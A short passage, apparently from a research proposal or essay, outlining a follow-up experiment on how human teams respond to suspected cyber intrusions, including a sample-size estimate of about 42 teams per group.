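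If both groups made the same choice, that would suggest that people ignore their other forces even when they know about them. The researchers could then tell some teams that the enemy might be faking the signs of a break-in, to see whether this made them leave a compromised machine running. They would need about 42 teams in each group, more than Schneider and colleagues had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 60 per cent at the usual significance level.
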